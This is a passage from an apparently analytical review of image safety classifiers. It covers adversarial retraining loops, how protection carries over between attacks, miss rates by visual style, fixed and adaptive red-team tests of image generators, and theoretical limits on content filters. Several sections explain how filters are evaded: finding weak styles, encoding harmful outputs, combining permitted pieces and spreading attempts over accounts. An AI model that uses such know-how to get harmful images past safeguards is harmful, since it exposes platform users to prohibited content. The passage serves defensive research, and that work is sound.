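The share of entries that tricked the current classifier fell from 54.7% in the first round to 34.3%, 27.8% and 27.7% in the next three. Although the share barely changed between the last two rounds, the classifier was still improving, but more slowly, and the annotators were also getting better at tricking it. On the same test posts from the fourth round, the classifier that the annotators attacked in round 2 had a macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for hateful and permitted posts) of 60.9, the one from round 3 had 74.8, and the one from round 4 had 76.0.

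The classifiers also improved on HateCheck, a separate set of hate detection tests, from 60% to 95% accuracy. Vidgen and colleagues warn that HateCheck isn't a fully independent test, because they had given the annotators a list of known weaknesses similar to those it covers.

After the first retraining, the classifier got 91% of HateCheck's hateful entries right but only 67% of the permitted ones, a lower share than before. The first round had no contrast sets, and 65% of its entries were hateful. By the last classifier, accuracy on permitted entries had reached 93%. The researchers changed several things between rounds, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the contrast sets, but the pattern is what one would expect if a classifier needs matched permitted examples.

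A classifier can also learn its attackers' habits. When Vidgen and colleagues tested on posts by annotators whose work was not in the training data, performance dropped substantially. The equivalent test for an image classifier uses pictures from a generator that produced none of its training images.

### SPARED

*SPARED* (Bao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses repeated rounds of attack and retraining for images, with a model that learns as the attacker. It detects AI-generated and AI-edited images rather than harmful ones, so its results apply to safety classifiers only by analogy.

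The detector is a VLM with 9 billion parameters, built on Qwen3.5. It writes out its reasoning and then answers "real" or "fake". Bao and colleagues trained it with reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely, and rewarded only a correct verdict. The attacker is an image editor that receives a real photograph and an instruction for changing it. Its reward is

1, if the edit scores at least 0.7 for following the instruction, and the detector misjudges the original photograph or the edited one

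0, otherwise

A separate model, which doesn't change during training, scores how well the edit follows the instruction. Without this check, the attacker could earn the reward by barely editing the photograph.

The two models take turns training. In round 1, the detector trains on edits made by the untrained editor. The editor then trains against a fixed copy of the detector and edits the same photographs again, which produces a harder training set for round 2. Each model then takes another turn to complete round 3. Every edited photograph enters the training set with its original. Because the two have nearly the same content, composition and resolution, the detector has to find the traces of editing.

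The table gives accuracy on three outside test sets. DeepfakeJudge-Detect mixes fully generated images with edited photographs, and AnomReason contains photorealistic generated images. Holmes-Set contains images from ten families of generators that were absent from the training data.

| Detector | DeepfakeJudge-Detect | AnomReason | Holmes-Set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3.5 | 65.4% | 84.1% | 53.0% |
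| After introductory training | 69.6% | 77.8% | 65.7% |
| Round 1 (untrained editor) | 72.1% | 85.7% | 84.5% |
| Round 2 | 76.0% | 87.6% | 90.2% |
| Round 3 | 79.5% | 92.2% | 92.8% |

Accuracy rose in every round on all three sets. On Holmes-Set, more than two thirds of the gain after introductory training came in round 1, before the attacker had learned anything. On DeepfakeJudge-Detect, the final detector still labeled about 30% of real photographs as fake, a false positive rate that would be too high for an upload filter.

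Later detectors have had more training, so they might improve even without an opponent. To check this, Bao and colleagues continued training the round 1 detector in several other ways.

| Training after round 1 | DeepfakeJudge-Detect | AnomReason |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.1% | 85.7% |
| Same images, 4.7 times the budget | 74.3% | 88.0% |
| New photographs, untrained editor, 7.1 times the budget | 73.7% | 86.8% |
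| Trained attacker, fakes not paired with their originals | 73.2% | 85.2% |
| Trained attacker, no check on the edits | 66.7% | 81.1% |
| Trained attacker, full design (round 2) | 76.0% | 87.6% |
| Second round of the full design (round 3) | 79.5% | 92.2% |

The full three rounds worked better than either longer training or fresh data from a frozen attacker. The evidence for a single adversarial round is weaker, since training longer on the old images did slightly better on AnomReason (88.0% against 87.6%). But with longer training, the detector's results peaked early and then declined, and its accuracy on real photographs fell from the 60s into the 40s.

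Removing the check on the edits made the detector worse than it had been before the round. The attacker followed its instructions less often, and its median edit became 27% smaller. The attacker fooled the detector slightly more often because the smaller edits left less to detect. The detector then trained on photographs that had hardly changed but were labelled "fake", and it began to classify realistic pictures as fake. On DeepfakeJudge-Detect, it caught 95.1% of fakes but correctly identified only 38.2% of real photographs.

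### What carries over to harmful images

The labels in SPARED are almost certain to be right, because a photograph that has gone through an AI editor is AI-edited, whatever it shows. But a restyled picture of a stabbing is harmful only if the stabbing is still visible. An AI editor told to turn a photograph into a watercolour could do so perfectly and still fade the blood to a pink wash and blur the knife away. A safety version of the loop would therefore need to check that the harmful content remains, as well as that the editor followed the instruction.

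A safety classifier would also need different image pairs from SPARED's. SPARED's detector is supposed to learn the traces of editing, so only one image in each pair goes through the editor. A safety classifier should ignore those traces, so its harmful and permitted images should both come from the editor. Otherwise, it may learn to block any edited image.

The lessons about rewards and controls should also apply to image safety classifiers, because the failure they address doesn't depend on what the detector looks for. An attacker rewarded only for fooling the classifier could remove the harm from a picture, and the classifier's correct verdict would then count as a miss. Training on those pictures as harmful examples would raise the false positive rate. A developer would also need Bao and colleagues' controls to find out whether the attacker helps more than extra training or images.

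Such a loop might lower the miss rate in unseen styles, but this is a conjecture. SPARED trained on edited photographs and improved on images from generators absent from its training data, which is encouraging. But different generators may leave similar traces, whereas a woodcut and a watercolour of the same killing may have little in common besides their subject. A proper test would withhold several styles from the attacker and compare the resulting classifier with one trained on the same number of images from a generator that doesn't learn.

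### Learning from one's own errors

*SafeVision*, the image guardrail mentioned earlier, also trains in repeated rounds, but without an opponent. After each round, its developers run the model on a validation set and collect its mistakes. GPT-4o examines the mistakes and updates the written policy if they involve a kind of content it doesn't define. Four VLMs, including SafeVision itself, then vote on whether each image in the dataset belongs to its category under the new policy. The developers keep the images with enough weighted votes and train again. They stop when the size of the dataset stabilizes or the model no longer improves much.

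This can clean up labels and fill gaps in a policy, and SafeVision does not need a generator to make new images each round. But a validation set only reveals weaknesses it has examples of. If it has no engravings, the model can miss every violent engraving without a recorded error. An opponent with a generator could make a violent engraving, find that the classifier misses it, and add it to the training set.

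The voting rule could even remove the images that would most improve the model. SafeVision's own vote has a weight of w × √epoch, where the epoch counts the rounds of training, and the other three models share the remaining weight equally. Suppose w is 0.25 and an image needs a total of 0.6 to stay in the training data. In round 1 each vote counts for 0.25, so a violent painting that only SafeVision fails to recognise gets 0.75 and stays. By round 4, SafeVision's vote counts for 0.5 and the others for about 0.17 each. The same painting now gets 0.5, and the rule removes it as a suspected labelling error. The values of w and the cut-off are hypothetical, but whenever the weight of SafeVision's own vote grows over the rounds, the model can increasingly discard images it doesn't recognise.

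SafeVision reaches 92.0% accuracy on one of its developers' own test sets, 8.6 points above GPT-4o. That figure reflects the whole training procedure, so it doesn't show how much the repeated rounds contributed.

### Whether training on some attacks protects against others

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, measured how well protection against known attacks carries over to new ones. They trained object-recognition networks against two standard pixel attacks, one that limits the change to each pixel (L∞) and one that limits the total size of the change (L2). They then tested the networks on six other attacks, which included warping the image and adding optimised patterns of fog or snow. For each attack, they calculated

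robustness = 100 × (accuracy of the network under attack) / (accuracy of a network trained on that attack)

with both accuracies summed over six strengths of attack. A score of 100 means that the network does as well as one trained on the attack. The strengths in the table refer to the attack used in training.

| Training | Accuracy on ordinary images | Robustness to L∞ | Average robustness to six unseen attacks |
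|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| L∞, strength 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| L∞, strength 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| L∞, strength 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| L2, strength 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |
| L∞ and L2 together, strengths 16 and 4,800 | 68.4% | 81.5 | 50.9 |

Training on one attack gave substantial protection against others, even quite different ones. But raising the strength of the L∞ attack from 4 to 16 improved robustness to that attack while reducing robustness to the unseen ones. Training on both attacks took twice the computation of L2 training alone and added only 0.2 points. Networks trained directly on an attack scored above 80 on it.

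If the same holds for style, a few rounds of training against oil paintings should help somewhat with other styles, but many more rounds could make the classifier worse on those styles. The developer might not notice, because the miss rate for oil paintings would keep falling. However, styles are not optimised distortions, and the experiment measured object recognition, so its numbers don't apply here.

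Training on varied alterations may also provide some of this protection with less effort. Kang and colleagues found that training on repainted photographs raised average robustness to the unseen attacks only from 13.2 to 14.6, while training on random mixtures of simple alterations raised it to 23.2, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary images. *Evaluating Robustness to Unforeseen Adversarial Attacks*, a later benchmark with eighteen new attacks, also found a range of methods that improve robustness to unseen attacks.

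### How the rounds go wrong

A classifier can get worse on old styles while it improves on new ones. In SPARED's last round, average accuracy on Holmes-Set rose from 90.2% to 92.8%, but accuracy on one family of images, those from the generator Janus, fell from 86.5% to 73.1%. The other nine families gained an average of about 4 points, so the loss doesn't show in the overall average. Bao and colleagues attribute the drop to the attacker's all-or-nothing reward, which doesn't keep every family represented at a suitable difficulty.

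Keeping the old data in the training set helps. Vidgen and colleagues' classifier trained on everything before round 4 had a macro F1 of 92.0 on test posts from round 1 and 76.0 on those from round 4. A classifier trained only on posts from round 4 scored 72.3 and 69.6, so it did worse even on posts from its own round. The comparison shows that the newest attacks can't replace the earlier ones as training data, but it doesn't measure forgetting, because the second classifier was never trained on the older posts.

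Attackers can also keep reusing a few tricks. Some of Vidgen and colleagues' annotators reused one sentence and changed only the group it insulted. The classifier easily learned to recognise these templates, and the researchers banned them. A trained generator can fail more completely. Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training*, trained a language model to write difficult examples for a text safety classifier at Apple. With loosely constrained training methods, the generator soon collapsed into producing repeated phrases and strings of symbols. A method that penalises the generator for moving too far from its previous version was more stable.

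An image attacker could get stuck in a similar way, producing only ink drawings once those get past the classifier. The developer can prevent this by assigning styles to the attacker, much as Vidgen and colleagues assigned each annotator a different target group in the last round. SPARED's attacker must follow instructions from a varied collection, which probably has the same effect.

The most damaging failure occurs when the generated content drifts so that its labels become wrong. Ilin and colleagues rewarded their generator for text that was hard to classify. It learned to write unsafe text when prompted for safe text, and safe text when prompted for unsafe text, so the classifier's correct answers counted as errors. The table shows the effect on ToxicChat, a test set of real chatbot conversations.

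| Classifier | F1 | PR-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Before training on the generator's examples | 0.686 | 0.737 |
| After examples from a generator fine-tuned on hard cases | 0.572 | 0.783 |
| After examples from a generator also rewarded for difficulty | 0.566 | 0.776 |
| After a second round with that reward | 0.470 | 0.694 |

The first step improved the ranking (PR-AUC) even though F1 fell, so a new threshold might have recovered the loss. By the last step, the ranking was also worse than at the start, which changing the threshold cannot fix.

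Ilin and colleagues tried to remove bad labels by discarding the 20% of examples with the highest loss before fine-tuning the generator. This is risky for style variants because a harmful painting that the classifier scores at 0.05 has a loss of 3.0. This kind of filter can't distinguish it from a labelling error, so it would discard the misses that matter most. Someone has to look at the image to tell a miss from a labelling error.

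The judge also has to stay the same from round to round. In *Fence*, Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026) used one language model to write training examples for chatbot guardrails and another to tell those examples from real user messages. When they updated both models' instructions together, the second model gradually began to sort messages into safe and harmful instead of real and synthetic, so they kept its instructions fixed. A judge of harmful content could drift in the same way if the loop adjusted it.

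People should therefore check a random sample of the images that the judge keeps in each round. Once a large share of the supposed misses turn out to be harmless, as in the later round of the painting example, the developer needs a better judge before continuing. Many harmful variants may still be undiscovered at that point, and users can keep trying new ones after the classifier has stopped learning.

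## Why new variants keep getting through

A developer cannot train a classifier on every kind of image it will have to classify, because each way that images can vary multiplies the number of kinds. Suppose a policy on violence covers 50 sub-topics, and each can appear in 20 contexts, 10 regions of the world and 100 styles. That makes 50 × 20 × 10 × 100 = 1,000,000 combinations. A training set of 10,000 images, about as many as Google generated for each policy of ShieldGemma 2, covers at most 1% of them, so the classifier has to generalise to the rest.

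Smaller combinations are easier to cover. There are only 5,000 pairs of a sub-topic and a style, so 10,000 images could include every pair twice. But if the developer picks the combinations at random, about 14% of the pairs, nearly 700, don't appear at all. For those missing pairs, the classifier has to combine what it learned about the sub-topic in other styles with what it learned about the style from other sub-topics. This can go wrong, as it did in Kempf and colleagues' experiments, where adding sketches of some objects made the models slightly worse at naming sketches of others.

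The list of styles also keeps growing, and in this example each new style adds 10,000 combinations, as many as there are images in the training set. The count of 100 separate styles is itself a simplification, because styles blend into one another and come in different strengths, like the six strengths of oil painting in UnsafeBench.

### Repeated attempts

Suppose the classifier generalises well and misses only 1% of harmful images. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n harmful images gets through is

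1 − (1 − m)^n

where m is the miss rate. At m = 1%, the chance is 9.6% in 10 attempts and 63.4% in 100. It passes one half at the 69th attempt.

A better classifier delays this but doesn't prevent it. With a miss rate of 0.1%, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts gets through falls to 9.5%, but with 1,000 attempts it is back to 63%. A persistent person therefore needs ten times as many attempts when the miss rate is ten times lower, which is a modest obstacle when an image generator takes a few seconds per picture.

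On a large platform, harmful images get through even if nobody is trying to evade the filter. Majumdar and colleagues judged 2.7% of random Bluesky posts to be unsafe. At that rate, a hundred million posts would include 2.7 million unsafe ones, and a classifier that missed 1% of those would let 27,000 through.

The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, whatever happened to the earlier ones, which is often false. A classifier normally gives the same image the same score every time, so uploading one picture a hundred times amounts to a single attempt. Similar pictures also tend to pass or fail together, as the different painted versions of one photograph probably did in UnsafeBench.

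Independence fails in a more important way when some styles are much weaker than others. Suppose the classifier misses 0.1% of harmful images in 98 of the 100 styles and half of them in the other two. Its average miss rate is

(98 × 0.1% + 2 × 50%) / 100 = 1.1%

which is almost the same as before. The table shows how much the outcome now depends on who chooses the styles, and how.

| Choice of style | At least one miss in 10 attempts | At least one miss in 100 attempts | Average number of misses in 100 attempts |
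|---|---|---|---|
| A new random style for each attempt | 10.5% | 66.8% | 1.1 |
| One random style for all attempts | 3.0% | 11.3% | 1.1 |
| One of the two weak styles for all attempts | 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 50 |

The first two rows have the same average number of misses, but in the second row nearly all of them come from the one person in fifty who happens to use a weak style. Each of the other 49 has less than a 10% chance of getting anything through in 100 attempts. The repetition formula therefore overstates the risk from someone who keeps to one random style, and greatly understates the risk from someone who has found a weak style and succeeds half the time.

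An overall miss rate hides this difference. A test with ten harmful images in each style would produce about 11 misses in 1,000 images, or 1.1%, and about ten of those misses would come from the two weak styles. If the test set follows the platform's ordinary traffic, and each weak style accounts for one harmful image in a thousand, the average drops to 0.2%. If the test set leaves out the weak styles, it drops to 0.1%. Each figure is correct for its own mix of styles, but someone trying to get past the classifier can concentrate on the weak ones.

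Breaking down results by style can reveal a severe weakness with as few as ten images per style. A classifier that misses half the images in a style has only a 0.1% chance of catching all ten. Milder weaknesses require larger samples, because a classifier that misses 10% of the images would still catch all ten about 35% of the time, making the style look safe. A breakdown also can't reveal weaknesses in styles that the testers didn't include.

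A developer who relies on the average can also choose the wrong improvements. If retraining halves the miss rate in all 98 strong styles, the average falls only from 1.10% to 1.05%, and images in the two weak styles get through as often as before. If retraining instead lowers the miss rate in the two weak styles to match the rest, the average falls to 0.1%.

These numbers are invented, and researchers have published little on how much miss rates vary across styles in real classifiers. Results for other kinds of variation suggest that average accuracy can be a poor guide to accuracy on a particular kind of image. In SPARED's last round, for example, overall accuracy rose while accuracy on images from one generator fell sharply.

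### Fixed tests and searches

A fixed test uses the same attempts for every version of a system. In September 2026, OpenAI ran such a test on the two models in ChatGPT Images 2.5, GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst and GPT-Image-2.5-Flare, using prompts written to provoke violations. With all of OpenAI's safeguards in place, which check both requests and images, users would have seen an unsafe image for 1.09% of the prompts with Sunburst and 1.41% with Flare. The figure for the previous version, ChatGPT Images 2.0, was 1.64%, and neither new model's difference from it is statistically significant.

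OpenAI also broke the results down by policy area. The table shows four of the nine areas. It gives the full outcome for Sunburst but only the unsafe images for the other two.

| Policy area | Sunburst: safe image | Sunburst: blocked | Sunburst: unsafe image shown | Flare: unsafe image shown | Images 2.0: unsafe image shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% | 1.04% | 2.07% |
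| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% | 1.93% | 1.93% |
| Extremism | 84.6% | 15.4% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 2.56% |
| Wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% | 3.27% | 2.45% |
| All nine areas | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% | 1.41% | 1.64% |

The safeguards' effectiveness varies more by type of content than the 1.09% average suggests. For sexual content, Sunburst seldom responded with a safe image, so safety depended almost entirely on blocking. Of the prompts that didn't lead to a safe image, only about 0.6% got an unsafe one past the safeguards. For wrongdoing, most prompts led to a safe image, but about 22% of the rest got an unsafe one past the safeguards. Both percentages are rough because OpenAI's "blocked" category can include prompts that would have produced a harmless image. If it does, the true percentages are higher.

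Even large differences are not significant because the samples are small. The percentages for sexual content fit a set of 193 prompts, of which one got through with Sunburst, two with Flare and four with Images 2.0. OpenAI used a McNemar test, which uses only the prompts that had different outcomes with the two versions and gives the probability that a fair coin would split them at least as unevenly. At best, Sunburst improved on Images 2.0 on three sexual prompts and got worse on none. Three coin tosses all land the same way a quarter of the time, so the drop from four failures to one could easily be luck. The perfect result for extremism appears to rest on 39 prompts. A system that failed on 7% of such prompts would still have about a 6% chance of stopping all 39.

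OpenAI acknowledges that its results apply to a fixed set of adversarial prompts and to the safeguards as configured for the test, and that the automated labels may contain errors. It did not report results by visual style, so a style that usually gets through could be hidden in the 1.09%.

A fixed test works well for comparing versions of a system, since any difference in results must come from the system and not the prompts. An adaptive tester chooses each new attempt based on how the system handled earlier ones, and so can measure how often it fails on the styles it handles badly. In the example with 100 styles, a fixed test with equal numbers of images in each style would find a miss rate of 1.1%, while an adaptive tester who had settled on a weak style would find 50% for the same classifier.

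In an outside adaptive test of nudity safeguards, the security company White Circle found newer models easier to get past than their predecessors, according to Watson's *Forscher knacken Nacktbild-Sperren von OpenAI und Google*. EURweb, a weaker, second-hand source, reports that 7.8% of attempts succeeded against GPT-Image-2.5-Flare and 3.3% against the older GPT-Image-2. Watson doesn't give these two figures. White Circle suggested that more capable models may be better at following unusual instructions, or that developers may have put capabilities ahead of safeguards, but Watson says there is no proof of either. EURweb attributes the 13% in headlines such as Infobae's *Un método de ataque logró que ChatGPT generara desnudos en el 13%* (2026) to DALL·E 3, which dates from 2023.

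White Circle's percentages are not comparable with OpenAI's. OpenAI tested many kinds of harm and counted one outcome per prompt. White Circle tested only nudity and counted an attempt as successful if any of three images broke the rules, which by itself raises the figure. If the images were independent, 7.8% per attempt would correspond to about 2.7% per image, and 3.3% to about 1.1%. If they usually passed or failed together, the rate per image would be close to the rate per attempt.

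The success rate of an adaptive test also depends on the skill of the search, so a high rate doesn't mean that ordinary users often see prohibited images. Flare could have done better than its predecessor on OpenAI's sexual prompts and worse in White Circle's search, with both results correct. According to Infobae, a White Circle engineer told reporters that tests of image generators lack agreed minimum standards. That lack makes such differences hard to resolve. The two tests show how the choice of test can change the result, but neither compared visual styles, so they provide no miss rate for paintings or cartoons.

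### Variants before image generators

People made many variants of harmful images before image generators were available. For example, users constantly copy hateful memes, alter them and merge them with other pictures. Qu, who also led the UnsafeBench study, examined this process in her 2024 dissertation, *Mitigating Risks in Real-World and AI-Generated Visual Content*. She used 4.3 million images posted between June 2016 and July 2017 on the politics board of 4chan, an anonymous forum with little moderation.

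Users have merged the "Happy Merchant", an antisemitic caricature, with a politician, a country, a news channel and other memes, such as Pepe the Frog. Hash matching can miss these variants because their hashes can be very different from the original's.

To trace them, Qu used the way CLIP's embeddings combine. If e_A is the embedding of the caricature and e_B that of another picture, an image that merges the two often has an embedding

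e_C ≈ α × e_A + (1 − α) × e_B

where α is the weight of the caricature. Qu added the embeddings of the caricature and a picture of Donald Trump with equal weights, then searched the 4chan images for the one closest to the result. It combined elements of both. The same method works with words in place of the second picture, though after trying ten pairs of images and texts, Qu gave the text a weight of 0.8 because smaller weights often had little effect.

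A simplified example with two-number embeddings shows why a similarity filter can miss merged images. Suppose the caricature's embedding is (1, 0), the other picture's is (0, 1) and the merged image's is (0.5, 0.5). Cosine similarity, a standard measure of how close two embeddings are, is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The merged image's similarity to the caricature is 0.71, so a filter that blocks anything above 0.8 lets it through. Lowering the limit to 0.7 would catch it but may also block harmless cartoons. A moderator can find the merged image by searching near (0.5, 0.5), but has to guess which picture users combined with the caricature.

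In many of these memes, the target of the hatred can change along with the appearance, so they aren't strictly style variants. They still pose the same problem for a filter, because users present a familiar harmful idea in a form that is new to the filter.

Nobody knows exactly how many such variants circulated. *A Quantitative Approach to Understanding Online Antisemitism* (2018) counted posts with the Happy Merchant on 4chan and Gab, another social network, and described its totals as a lower bound. The software used for the study labelled only groups of images that were unmistakably the caricature, and memes that incorporated it were harder to assess. The count was therefore most likely to miss the variants that were also most likely to evade a filter.

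Huang, Pan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Evolver* that hateful memes evolve continuously, which makes detection methods that rely on extensive training obsolete or ineffective. This seems too strong as a general claim, since a trained classifier can still catch the many memes that resemble older ones. The researchers instead have a VLM use information from related memes to reason about how a meme may have evolved, and they report that this improved existing VLMs on three public datasets. The VLM still has to recognise the images, but it can use related examples without retraining.

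Image generators have made variants easier to produce. As Qu points out, open-source generators let people create visual content quickly and at low cost, while most moderation tools were trained on real-world material. In 2016, merging two memes took some skill with an image editor, and making a version in a different painting style would have taken much more. Now a user can request either with a text prompt.

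### Theoretical limits

Some researchers argue that no filter can reliably recognise all prohibited content. Their proofs concern language models, so whether the results extend to image classifiers depends on which of the assumptions also hold for images.

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) considers semantic filters, which judge an output by its meaning instead of checking it for banned words. One argument in the paper uses Rice's theorem, a result from the theory of computation. The theorem states that no algorithm can determine, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. So no filter can correctly decide, for every program a language model might write, whether it is malware.

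Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory. It is even less relevant to still images, because an image is already complete, whereas a program's behaviour may emerge only when someone runs it. The number of possible images of any given size is also finite, at 2^24,000,000 for 1,000 by 1,000 pixels with 24 bits per pixel. A list with a verdict on each would be impractically long but could exist in principle, so undecidability does not explain why a classifier fails to recognise a painted stabbing.

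Their other argument is about codes and does apply to outputs of limited length. It starts from the principle that if an output is prohibited, so is any transformed version that the recipient can convert back. For example, encrypted instructions for tax fraud are as bad as the plain text if the recipient has the key.

To prove this, suppose a policy permits output a and prohibits output b. A reversible rule can swap a and b and leave everything else unchanged. If the model can follow any such rule a user gives it, then a may be a coded version of b, and a recipient who has the rule can recover b. By the starting principle, a filter without access to the user's rules must then prohibit a as well, which contradicts the policy. The only consistent policies are therefore to permit everything or to prohibit everything.

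By the same argument, two people could agree on a code in which a picture of a cat stands for a stabbing, though anyone else would see only a cat. The starting principle prohibits pictures for what an informed recipient could recover, but image policies mostly prohibit them for what they show an ordinary viewer. A painting of a stabbing is harmful under these policies because viewers can recognise the stabbing without a key. The information they use is in the pixels, so a classifier could in principle use it too.

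Two of the proof's other assumptions are also doubtful for images. The first is that the model applies the user's rule exactly. Glukhov and colleagues note that language models often make arithmetic mistakes, although a model that can run code could follow such rules. An image generator that redraws a picture usually changes some details, which may make the original impossible to recover. The second assumption is that the filter judges only the output. Glukhov and colleagues say their strict result doesn't cover filters that consider inputs and outputs together, as OpenAI's image checks do. A social network that receives a picture without any history is closer to the situation in the proof.

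They also point out that, even without a code, a user can obtain several permitted outputs in separate conversations and combine them into something prohibited. No filter that judges each output separately can prevent this. The method works only if the user knows how the parts fit together, which they note is not always the case. An image generator's filter may never receive the combined picture, but a social network's upload classifier will if somebody posts it there.

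The proof in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) constructs a language model that can solve a time-lock puzzle in its prompt and follow the harmful instructions inside. Such a puzzle hides a message until someone has done a set amount of computation. A filter that runs much faster than the model doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, so it can't distinguish the prompt from a harmless one. The result relies on standard assumptions in cryptography.

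The difference in computing power is realistic, since operators want filters that cost much less to run than the generators they protect. The model in the proof behaves in a contrived way, as Ball and colleagues concede, but they reply that vulnerabilities that looked artificial in theory have later led to real attacks. They cite the 2016 theft of more than $60 million through a flaw in contracts on the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. Their proof shows that a fast prompt filter cannot protect every possible model, but not how often filters fail with the generators people actually use.

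They also prove that an output filter can fail even with more computing time than the model if the harm is difficult to determine, for example in a complex business plan that quietly excludes certain clients. If harm is easy to determine, they note, an output filter is trivial to build. People can usually recognise a stabbing in an oil painting easily, so this result doesn't explain why a classifier misses it. But a task that is easy for people can still be difficult for a neural network, so "trivial" is too optimistic for pictures. People also disagree about some images, as the 78% agreement between UnsafeBench's annotators shows. More training images can help a classifier recognise the painted stabbing, but they can't resolve cases on which annotators disagree.

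### What an attempt costs

Glukhov and colleagues recommend treating this as a computer security problem, with measures such as access controls and user monitoring. Security engineers often accept that some attacks will succeed and try to make them more burdensome for the attacker. The repetition formula leaves out this burden. On a commercial image generator, attempts take time, often cost money and leave a record that the operator can connect to an account. OpenAI, for instance, says it suspends some accounts when it detects continuing misuse related to biological weapons.

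Suppose an operator suspends an account after five blocked attempts, and each attempt has a 1% chance of getting through. An account then has a 4.9% chance of producing at least one prohibited image before suspension, so a persistent person would need about 20 accounts on average to produce one. Needing that many accounts is a serious obstacle if they require a payment card or a verified phone number, and a small one if they are free.

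The same rule is much less effective against someone who already knows a weak style. If half their attempts get through, they have a 97% chance of at least one success before the fifth block, and they average five successes. Suspensions therefore offer the most protection while people are still searching for a weak style. If one person finds one and describes it to others, the others don't have to repeat the search. But a sudden increase in similar images makes the operator more likely to notice the weakness and update the classifier.

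The records also miss images that the classifier wrongly passes, because these don't count as blocked attempts. Unless a user reports such an image or the operator reviews a sample of passed images, the log shows only the blocked attempts of the person who made it. If someone runs an open-source generator at home, no company has a record of the attempts, though the finished image still has to pass the classifier of whatever platform they post it on.

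A style variant must also still convey the harm. For a given kind of restyling, the share of attempts that put a harmful image past the classifier is

share still harmful × miss rate among those images

The table illustrates this with hypothetical numbers.

| Restyling | Still shows the harm | Missed, if it still shows the harm | Harmful image gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 95% | 2% | 1.9% |
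| Moderate | 70% | 15% | 10.5% |
| Heavy | 20% | 40% | 8.0% |

Classifiers miss heavily restyled images most often, but most of those images no longer show anything prohibited. Restyling may often remove the prohibited content, since more than half of the photographs in UnsafeBench's repainting experiment failed the manual check.

This limits people who make variants, but only partly, because viewers can recognise a scene from far less detail than many classifiers need. A person may recognise a stabbing from a few lines of ink, but a network that relies on the texture of skin and blood may miss it. If better training reduced the miss rate for moderate restyling from 15% to 3%, the share that gets through would fall from 10.5% to 2.1%. Heavy restyling would then be the main problem, and many of those pictures would be so abstract that reviewers might disagree about whether they show any harm.

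## Telling stylised harm from legitimate art

A miss rate for paintings only makes sense if the policy prohibits those paintings. Reviewers who agree that a painting shows a stabbing may still disagree about whether a policy should prohibit it, because they disagree about whether the form of an image changes the harm it does.

### Does the form change the harm?

Qu and colleagues labelled UnsafeBench on the assumption that an image's artistic style doesn't change whether it is unsafe, although they called the question open. The best argument for their approach is that viewers recognise the same act in a photograph and in a painting. A rule about content is also easier to apply consistently than a rule about what counts as art. And since image generators can render any scene in any style, an exemption for paintings would cover almost anything a user wanted to post.

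The opposing view is that a photograph is evidence that something happened to a real person, while a painting is an artist's composition, often made to condemn what it shows. Removing the painting may prevent less harm than removing the photograph, and it deprives the public of some art, history or political criticism. The strength of each argument depends on the kind of content.

A central question about a sexual photograph is whether the person shown agreed to the picture and its publication. A painted nude may have had a willing model or no model at all, which is a good reason to treat it more leniently. But nudity rules also exist to keep explicit material away from children and from people who don't want to see it, and drawn pornography can be just as explicit as photographs. Riccio and colleagues cite a dictionary definition under which a painting is pornographic if its maker meant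 to arouse viewers rather than appeal to their aesthetic sense. A classifier can't detect intent directly, and some artists deliberately make the distinction unclear. Style doesn't settle the question either, because both photographs and paintings can be art or pornography.

A photograph of a killing shows a real victim, whose family may come across it. Goya's *The Third of May 1808*, a painting of an execution by firing squad, doesn't expose anyone in that way. But a war photograph can also be news, valuable because it records a real event. A generated painting of a mutilated body has no such value, and someone may post it purely to shock. A rule that banned photographs of violence but allowed paintings of it would remove the news photograph and keep the generated painting.

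The case for treating stylised images leniently is weakest for hate symbols. A swastika means the same thing in ink, in paint or in a photograph, and the antisemitic "Happy Merchant" is itself a cartoon, so a general exemption for cartoons would let it through. Context matters much more than style. A satirist may draw a swastika on a politician's sleeve to attack him, and a history museum may display one.

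Classifiers handle the hate category badly. In UnsafeBench, GPT-4V wrongly flagged 42.5% of the permitted images in this category and missed 14.4% of the hateful ones. Q16 wrongly flagged fewer (16.6%) but missed more (30.6%). Both passed 58 of the hateful images, including some with swastika tattoos and some with the Happy Merchant. UnsafeBench doesn't report how many of the wrongly flagged images were satire or history.

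There is a strong case for considering visual style when an image depicts a real person. A realistic fake photograph can convince viewers that someone did something they never did, which an obvious cartoon can't do. Political caricature also depends on a recognisable and usually unflattering likeness. But a sexual drawing of a colleague can humiliate her even if nobody mistakes it for a photograph. Since February 2026, it has been an offence under British law to intentionally create a "purported sexual image" of someone without their consent. According to Mondaq's *AI‑Generated Indecent Images*, the offence applies if the image appears to show the person nude or engaged in a sexual act.

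A sensible policy would probably treat these categories differently. It could prohibit hateful propaganda and sexual images of real people in every style, restrict other likenesses only when they are realistic enough to deceive, and give artists more room with nudity and gore. An operator also has milder options than blocking. Bluesky's separate "figurative" label, for example, makes it possible to treat drawn adult material differently from photographs.

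### How often classifiers block art

Riccio and colleagues measured how often three nudity classifiers flag art. They tested NudeNet, Yahoo's OpenNSFW2 and the dating company Bumble's Private Detector. Don't Delete Art, a group that campaigns against online censorship, supplied 143 contemporary works by almost 80 artists. All the works depict nudity, and online platforms, most often Instagram, censored them between 2016 and 2023. The researchers added 3,173 nudes from the online collection WikiArt and 3,043 pornographic images from Reddit. They assumed all the art was safe.

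| Share flagged as unsafe | NudeNet | OpenNSFW2 | Private Detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censored contemporary art | 34.7% | 47.9% | 21.5% |
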